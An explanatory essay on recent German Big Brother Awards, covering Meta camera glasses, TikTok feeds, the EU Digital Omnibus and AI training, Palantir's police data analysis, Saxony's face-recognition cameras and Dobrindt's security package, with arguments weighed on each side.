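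Scheibchen (2026), in *Fielmann und Apollo Optik erhalten „Überwachungs-Oscar“*, describes "pick-up artists" who use smart glasses to film themselves asking women they don't know for their phone numbers, then post the footage on social media. Other men have secretly filmed women in gyms and swimming pools. Scheibchen cites an Australian study that found smart glasses make such abuse easier than phone cameras do. This is plausible, because a woman who sees a phone pointed at her has a chance to object. Most buyers seem to be men. According to Lercher (2026), in *Galaxus verkauft viermal mehr Smart Glasses als 2025*, the Swiss retailer Galaxus sold four times as many smart glasses in 2026 as the year before, nine in ten of them to men.

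Strangers see some footage that the wearer never posted. Scheibchen refers to reports from Kenya, where workers at Meta's contractors had to view recordings from the glasses and prepare them for AI training. The material included people on the toilet, naked people and private messages, and the reports also described exploitative working conditions. Amazon and Google also had people review recordings, but those from the glasses include images, which may show a partner or child who never used the glasses.

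#### Is the shop to blame?

Niekrenz argued that the opticians share the blame. Smart glasses used to be for "geeks", she said, but thanks to the two chains people can now try them on in any German pedestrian zone. The chains advertise them as fashion. Fielmann calls them stylish "statement pieces" that make everyday life more convenient, and Apollo calls them "iconic". A church that makes its parishes use Microsoft also won in 2026. *«BigBrotherAwards» an Großnutzer von US-Technik vergeben* (2026), a news agency report in Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen, describes the winners in its headline as large-scale users of US technology.

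An optician has no control over Meta's servers or what a customer films, and the Galaxus figures suggest that people will buy the glasses elsewhere if opticians don't sell them. Yet customers trust an optician more than a gadget website, and the chains profit from that trust. They could use it to explain when filming strangers is illegal. The charge also fits Apollo better than the other awardee, because Apollo belongs to EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban and develops the glasses with Meta.

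#### What the glasses might do next

Adding face recognition to camera glasses would let wearers identify strangers. In 2024, two Harvard students demonstrated this by streaming video from a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a computer, which ran the faces through a public search engine and looked up names and addresses. Because other companies' services identified the people, the experiment showed what anyone could assemble and did not reveal a hidden function in the glasses. *Widerstand gegen Smart Glasses wächst* (Felber, 2026) reports that a Meta patent describing possible new functions has caused further alarm. Like the Alexa patents, it is evidence only of an idea. The objections to covert filming apply even without face recognition or the functions in the patent.

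#### Complaints and a lawsuit

In August 2026, before the jury announced its choice, HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, filed criminal complaints against Meta, Ray-Ban and others, according to the freenet article *Verkaufsstopp gefordert* (2026). Schurter (2026) reported in *«Perversling-Brillen»* that HateAid wants to stop the sale of the glasses in Germany.

The glasses might fall under a German rule that forbids people to make, sell or own communications devices that pass for everyday objects and are intended for secretly listening to or filming others. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency used an earlier version of this rule to ban My Friend Cayla, a talking doll much like Hello Barbie. Whether the glasses count as intended for secret filming depends largely on their recording light.

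The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) has taken a narrower approach, suing the seller of the Ray-Ban glasses over information that vzbv says is missing from the online shop. It has also started separate proceedings against Meta over its advertising and the design of the recording light. iBusiness' *Smart Glasses* (2026), which reported both cases on 24 November, mentions no ruling in either. A win against the shop would probably lead to better notices for buyers, but these would do little for the people they film.

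### Feeds and devices that decide for people

TikTok, which won the Social Media award in 2025, chooses each video by predicting what will keep a user watching. Digitalcourage accuses the company of manipulating people's political convictions and values, among other things, and FIfF (2025) reprinted Thilo Weichert's laudation. *Demokratie im Feed* (Jensen, Schrödel and Freihse, 2025) discusses a study which found that social media algorithms recommend political content to young people selectively and give parties at the political edges disproportionate visibility. Young people interviewed for *“Suddenly, a Whole Hour Is Gone.” Young People on TikTok* (Leibniz Institute for Media Research, 2025) tended to overlook that the algorithm might expose them to manipulation. Neither finding proves that anybody changed their mind. "Manipulation" also suggests intention, and a feed that promotes whatever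 holds attention could favour angry fringe parties without anyone at TikTok wanting it to.

The 2024 award for "technology paternalism" had no single recipient. In *Technology Paternalism*, Tangens (2024) directed it at devices that decide what is good for people, from a kettle that beeps at every touch to a phone that makes choices for its owner. She considered the convenient ones the most dangerous because nobody notices them. Her main example was a prototype phone without apps that Deutsche Telekom had shown in February 2024. Its AI would book a flight, a hotel and "a good restaurant" on request. The AI phone that Telekom released in 2025 still had apps. Tangens asked how the AI would determine that a restaurant was good, and whether the restaurant might have paid to be chosen. That is a sound question for any assistant that presents one answer instead of a list. She also argued that people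 lose skills they no longer practise, such as reading a map. This is true of some skills, but people have always given up old skills for useful tools, and she did not explain which are worth keeping.

### The Digital Omnibus and AI training

Most of these companies want the data to train their models. In 2026 the jury gave its Europe award to a legislative proposal that would make this easier, the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus". The Commission presented two proposals under that name on 19 November 2025. The award is for the one that would change the GDPR, which Scheibchen still described as a planned law in late September 2026. The other, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act and has been in force since July 2026. The Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner's *Privacy in Bavaria* (2026) lists it separately. The AI Act in principle leaves data protection law untouched, as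 DFN (2026), the legal newsletter of Germany's research network, points out, so the rules for training on personal data are in the GDPR.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". To rely on legitimate interest, the company must weigh its own interest against the rights of the people concerned. Meta uses this basis to train its AI on public posts by adult users in Europe. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused in urgent proceedings to stop the training.

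The Commission's proposal would make three main changes here. First, it would state in law that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights and interests, and people would get an unconditional right to object. Second, sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, could remain in a training set if the developer had tried to keep them out and removing them would take disproportionate effort. Third, information would not count as personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another company could.

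Digitalcourage says the plan would "declare personal data as unowned property" for technology and advertising companies to appropriate. The phrase is legally odd, since nobody owns personal data under the present law either. It matters more how much of people's informational self-determination would survive. The new definition of personal data is the most far-reaching part of the plan, because the GDPR does not protect data that are not personal. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt this definition.

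The Commission argues it is simplifying rules that have become hard to follow. It expects the whole package to save businesses up to five billion euros in administrative costs by 2029, and it wants to give developers legal certainty while keeping the core of the GDPR. The argument has some merit, because a small European company can't afford Meta's lawyers and gains more from a clear rule than Meta does.

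The vzbv also wants clarity, but with stronger protection. Its first detailed response was *Digitaler Omnibus: Verfehlte Ziele, geschwächte Rechte* ("missed goals, weakened rights", 2025). In a survey cited in vzbv's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), more than eight in ten consumers said that trust in how a company handles data was important in deciding whether to use its services.

A right to object is most useful to people who know that a company has their data. Meta can notify its users before it trains on their posts, but it cannot easily notify other people mentioned in those posts. Once a model has been trained on a post, removing one person's data from the model is very difficult.

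## Police data analysis and face recognition

In 2019 the jury gave an award to Peter Beuth, then interior minister of Hesse, for buying software from the US company Palantir and letting the police use it to link their records. Hesse was Palantir's first customer in Germany. The investor Peter Thiel co-founded the company with financial support from the CIA, and its customers include the FBI and the Pentagon.

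### What Hessendata does

The software is called Gotham, and Hesse's adapted version is Hessendata. It performs automated data analysis, linking separate police databases and searching them together. It treats people, phones, cars, addresses and events as objects and connects two of them when both appear in the same record. According to *Peter Beuth* (Gössner, 2019), it draws on police files, intercepted calls and messages, residents' registers, the central register of foreigners, and social media.

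Hessendata, which Hesse's police called "a quantum leap in police work", searches several databases at once. If a detective enters the number plate of a car seen near a burgled jeweller's, the screen might show the owner, a man the owner has phoned four times, and a woman who reported a collision with the car two years ago. Searching the databases one by one would take much longer, and the detective would probably not look for the collision. Hessendata can also produce movement profiles and personal dossiers, and flag signs of unusual behaviour. Officers who are following someone can use a mobile version.

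### Gössner's objections and the replies

Gössner said that Hessendata abolishes purpose limitation because it mixes data collected to solve crimes with data collected to avert dangers. Hesse later argued before the Federal Constitutional Court that the software only evaluates data the police already hold lawfully. "Abolishes" is too strong, since the law lets the police reuse data under certain conditions. But Hesse's argument doesn't address the case of the woman in the example, who reported a collision and now appears in a burglary inquiry.

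She also illustrates his next point, that witnesses, victims and chance acquaintances can attract police attention. A mistake could be serious, because Hesse had just allowed its police to hack phones and use electronic tags before anyone had committed a crime. The state responded that only authorised officers could use the system and that it logged their searches. These safeguards discourage officers from looking up their neighbours but do little to protect someone who turns up in a legitimate search.

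Gössner also worried about Palantir's access. Up to six of its developers had installed the software with their own laptops, and they kept access for maintenance. He said nobody could rule out data flowing to the United States, where secret services might demand it. The ministry replied that the system ran on the state's own servers under police supervision, and Palantir's standard answer is that customers control their data. Gössner had no evidence of a leak, but the technical head of the state computing centre that housed the servers told a parliamentary inquiry that he did not know who had access. Bavaria later had a Fraunhofer institute examine the source code of its own version. The institute found no back doors, but the police still depend on a foreign supplier.

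Gössner's complaint about secret algorithms is convincing only for some functions. Palantir treats its methods as a trade secret, while Hesse told the court that it used no self-learning software and that officers drew the conclusions. An officer can check a link between two people by opening the record behind it, but it is much harder to check why a program flags someone's behaviour as unusual.

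The last objection concerned how the ministry bought the software. In May 2016 Beuth and other officials visited Palantir in California. According to Gössner, they had been looking for software to fight cybercrime but came home wanting a tool to fight terrorism, and considered only Palantir. The ministry cited the terrorist threat to justify buying without open competition, and said no other company could deliver what it needed. The governing parties on the inquiry committee found the purchase lawful, but the opposition disagreed.

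The official price was one cent. The ministry admitted to *Spiegel Online* that this was "not the actual price" but kept the real figure secret, citing public safety. This was its weakest reply, since it is hard to see how knowing the price could help a terrorist. Borchers also cites 600,000 euros for training.

### The judgment of February 2023

On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the Hessian law and a similar one in Hamburg. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), an association that litigates civil-rights cases, had organised the complaints for a group of journalists, lawyers and activists. It filed the Hessian complaint in the summer of 2019, within weeks of the gala, but such a case takes longer than that to prepare, so the award did not prompt it.

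The judges struck down the rules that let the police analyse data to prevent listed crimes, because the rules did not require a sufficiently specific danger. Hamburg had not yet used this power and lost it immediately. Hesse's police, who were using Hessendata about 14,000 times a year, could continue under restrictions until the end of September 2023. Hesse changed its law that summer and kept the software.

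The court accepted automated data analysis in principle. The police may run far-reaching analyses if there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. A legislature can permit such analyses in less serious situations if it tightly limits the data and the methods.

The judges shared more of Gössner's concerns than this outcome suggests. They held that linking lawfully collected data is a new interference with informational self-determination, and that including uninvolved people makes it more serious. They saw particular risks in self-learning systems whose results people cannot trace, and warned that software from private or foreign suppliers might allow unnoticed manipulation or access. They did not rule on how Hesse had awarded the contract.

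The court treated the use of witnesses' data in such analyses as a reason for stricter conditions. At the 2025 gala, Elisabeth Niekrenz overstated the judgment in *Federal Minister of the Interior Alexander Dobrindt* (Niekrenz, 2025), saying the court had ruled that the police must never use witnesses' data this way.

Palantir's business in Germany has grown since the judgment. By the end of 2025 the police in Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria used its software, and Baden-Württemberg had bought it and passed a law to permit its use. The GFF has challenged the laws in North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria as well. In *KI für alle*, Jennissen (September 2026) described a wave of new federal and state police laws built around AI.

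### Saxony's hidden cameras

Hessendata mostly finds people through names and numbers. The Saxon police can also search by face, and received a Big Brother Award for this in 2024. From 2019 they installed cameras near the Polish border that photograph number plates and the people inside passing cars. The system, called PerIS, identifies people biometrically by comparing their faces with stored photos of people the police are looking for. The cameras also capture passing pedestrians and cyclists.

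A state law allowed the cameras within 30 kilometres of the border, an area covering about half of Saxony, but only if they were visible. Rosengart (2024) reported in *Saxony Police* that the police had also acquired a covert version that fits in a parked car or a bush. Police forces across Germany borrowed it. Herpertz (2024), a Pirate Party politician, quotes an official answer confirming that Berlin prosecutors used fixed and vehicle-mounted cameras in two sets of cases about cross-border gangs.

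The state law expired at the end of 2023, and the interior ministry had announced that it would stop using PerIS in its existing form. The cameras stayed in use, although Rosengart had wondered whether they would be left standing as dummies. On 15 December 2023 the ministry had opened seven new camera pillars in Zittau and announced them in *Erfolgsmodell »PerIS« wird erweitert* (2023), calling the system a "model of success" in the title. Nine months later the state's data protection commissioner, Juliane Hundert, wrote in *Gesichtserkennung in Sachsen ist ein tiefer Eingriff in die Grundrechte* (2024) that the Görlitz police were using fixed and mobile cameras in criminal investigations. The police had evidently switched to another legal basis.

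Rosengart identified this as a provision on video observation in the Code of Criminal Procedure, which does not mention face recognition. *PerIS: Police bypassed data protection authority with real-time face recognition* (heise online) reports that Hundert considers the system unconstitutional and that the police developed it without consulting her.

### Live and retrospective identification

Live identification compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people in real time, so officers can stop someone on the spot. In retrospective identification, the police search recordings later, as Hamburg's police did with videos of street protests. Rosengart accused the police of blurring the distinction by setting PerIS to wait a few seconds and then calling the search retrospective.

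The AI Act closes this loophole, at least on paper. Its definition of "real-time" includes short delays, precisely so that nobody can evade the rules by waiting. Since February 2025 the Act has banned the police from using live identification in public places, with exceptions for:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
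- finding suspects in listed serious crimes

A country must pass its own law to use these exceptions. A court or independent authority must also approve each use. In urgent cases the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

The rules for retrospective identification are looser than those for real-time identification. The Act classes it as high-risk and will require approval for most searches once those rules apply. However, the police can request approval up to 48 hours later, and the offence does not have to be on a list. The Act also forbids searches that have no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat or a missing person. A retrospective search may not be less intrusive than a live one, since a recording can reveal who attended a demonstration months ago.

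#### A hundred false alarms

If live cameras check 100,000 faces a day at a station and wrongly match 0.1 per cent of them, they produce 100 false alarms a day. If ten wanted people also pass and the system recognises eight, the police receive 108 alarms, of which only about one in fourteen is correct. An officer can dismiss many of the false alarms by comparing two photos, but some innocent travellers will have to show their papers.

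The figure of 0.1 per cent is close to the official result of a Federal Police trial, which tested face recognition with about 300 volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. The Interior Ministry reported that the systems recognised over 80 per cent of the volunteers and had a false-match rate below 0.1 per cent. The Chaos Computer Club, one of the groups behind the Big Brother Awards, cited a rate of 0.67 per cent from the same trial, which counted an alarm from any one of three systems. At that rate, 90,000 travellers a day would trigger about 600 false alarms.

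These figures are out of date, and the best software now makes far fewer errors. But the number of false matches also depends on how many faces the police search. If they compare one photo with a billion faces online, even an error rate of one in a million produces a thousand false matches.

### Dobrindt's search of the internet

A search on that scale is part of the "security package" for which Alexander Dobrindt, the federal interior minister, won his 2025 award. An officer would upload a photo, and software would look for the same face across the public internet, perhaps in a party picture or a report on a protest. heise online's *Massive criticism of Dobrindt's new edition of the "security package"* reports that the leaked draft gave this power to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), the Federal Police and the migration office. Niekrenz pointed out that the police could also use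 it to look for witnesses.

She objected above all to the likely suppliers, Clearview AI and PimEyes. Both compute facial measurements from pictures of everybody they can find, with or without their consent. Several European authorities have fined Clearview but have not yet managed to collect, and PimEyes has moved from Poland to the Seychelles and then to Georgia. It would be odd for the police to buy from companies that are evading the authorities.

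The package would also let the BKA use automated data analysis. Niekrenz compared Palantir's software to *Minority Report*, a film in which the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Linking records is very different from predicting murders, though she explains in her notes that customers can add AI components to Palantir's Gotham. Her better evidence is the list of offences, which included betting fraud and receiving stolen goods. These are hard to reconcile with the threshold the Constitutional Court had set two years earlier.

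#### The government's case

The government says the package will improve national security and make the police more efficient, according to Newsflare's *Germany's massive biometric surveillance to strengthen security or undermine freedoms?* (2025). At a parliamentary hearing on 21 September 2026, BKA vice-president Martina Link argued that using an outside service such as PimEyes would spare the police from collecting and storing the pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids (Köver, 2026, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*). Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP added that officers would need a specific reason for each search and that private communication would remain protected.

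Link's argument creates a problem for her own side, because the Act bans anyone, including a supplier, from using AI to build a face database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. An expert report for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and a study by the Bundestag's research service concluded that an internet face search cannot work without such a database. If they are right, the police could use the new power only with a database that the Act prohibits.

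Poitz's point deserves more weight because the computer has to measure everyone's face before it can find one person's. This is true even when a detective has a good reason to search, such as a photo of a murder suspect, and even though the bill does not let officers browse at random.

Nearly all the experts outside the police wanted changes. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at a federal college for public administration, worried most about automated data analysis. He called it probably the most powerful instrument legislators had had to decide on in 25 years.

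#### Where the bills stand

The government presented the package of three bills in April 2026. Opponents had collected more than 167,000 signatures by the bills' first reading in the Bundestag in July, according to *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (Baack, 2026). The bills were still in committee at the September hearing, and no final vote is known.

Live identification has got further, in a separate reform of the Federal Police Act. The governing parties added a power to compare live images from surveillance cameras with biometric data, as the agency report *Bundespolizei soll biometrische Gesichtserkennung erhalten* (2026) describes. The Bundestag voted for the reform in July, but without the absolute majority it needed. It voted again on 25 September, on the text as amended in committee, and reached that majority, ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*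 (2026) reports. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, agreed the same day, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

### One number for every office

The jury gave Dobrindt a second award that evening in Bielefeld, for a different plan. Scheibchen reports that Dobrindt's ministry wants to turn the tax ID into a universal personal number that authorities can use to link their data. Digitalcourage says this would make the population "fully transparent".

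Everyone registered in Germany has a tax ID, including babies. A 2021 law already provides for about fifty kinds of public register to use it as a common identifier, so the plan extends a policy the jury condemned in 2020. The number makes records easier to link, because software no longer has to work out whether the Anna Schmidt in one register is the Anna Schmidt in another, but it doesn't itself score or recognise anybody.

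Supporters of a common identifier usually argue that it is convenient, since parents would not have to send the same birth certificate to several offices. It would also reduce mix-ups between people with similar names, one of the dangers Gössner saw in Hessendata. But the Constitutional Court warned in its 1983 census judgment that a uniform identifier could help the state assemble complete profiles of its citizens. The inefficiency of separate registers with separate numbers protects people from a government that would like to have such profiles.

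### AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty

Other groups make many of the same criticisms but propose more detailed remedies. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International sent two German ministers an open letter, *Gewährleisten Sie den Schutz der Menschen und Menschenrechte* (2023). They asked for a ban on both live and retrospective identification in public places. They also wanted a public register of high-risk AI with no exemption for the police, published assessments of how such AI affects fundamental rights, and no blanket exception for national security.

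Digitalcourage, the organiser of the awards, shares these aims. It signed the statement attached to the letter, which also called for a ban on predictive policing. The laudations have a different emphasis. Rosengart demanded that biometric surveillance not become normal and regretted that the Act contains no overall ban, but he did not discuss registers or impact assessments. Gössner and Niekrenz spent much of their time on Thiel's politics and Palantir's links to the American state. The letter mentions no supplier, and its demands would apply equally to a European replacement for Palantir.

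The campaigners lost on most of these points. The final Act permits live identification in exceptional cases and retrospective identification more widely, exempts national security, and keeps police entries in a non-public part of the register.

AlgorithmWatch now relies on the Act's ban on mass collection of faces. At the September 2026 hearing, its expert Pia Sombetzki argued that the planned face search conflicts with this ban and that the bill's duties to delete data would have no effect in practice. She called the package the technical precondition for tracking everyone in public spaces. A search tool alone would not make that possible, since someone must photograph a person before the police can search for the face. The Federal Police reform, which parliament passed four days after she spoke, covers the cameras.
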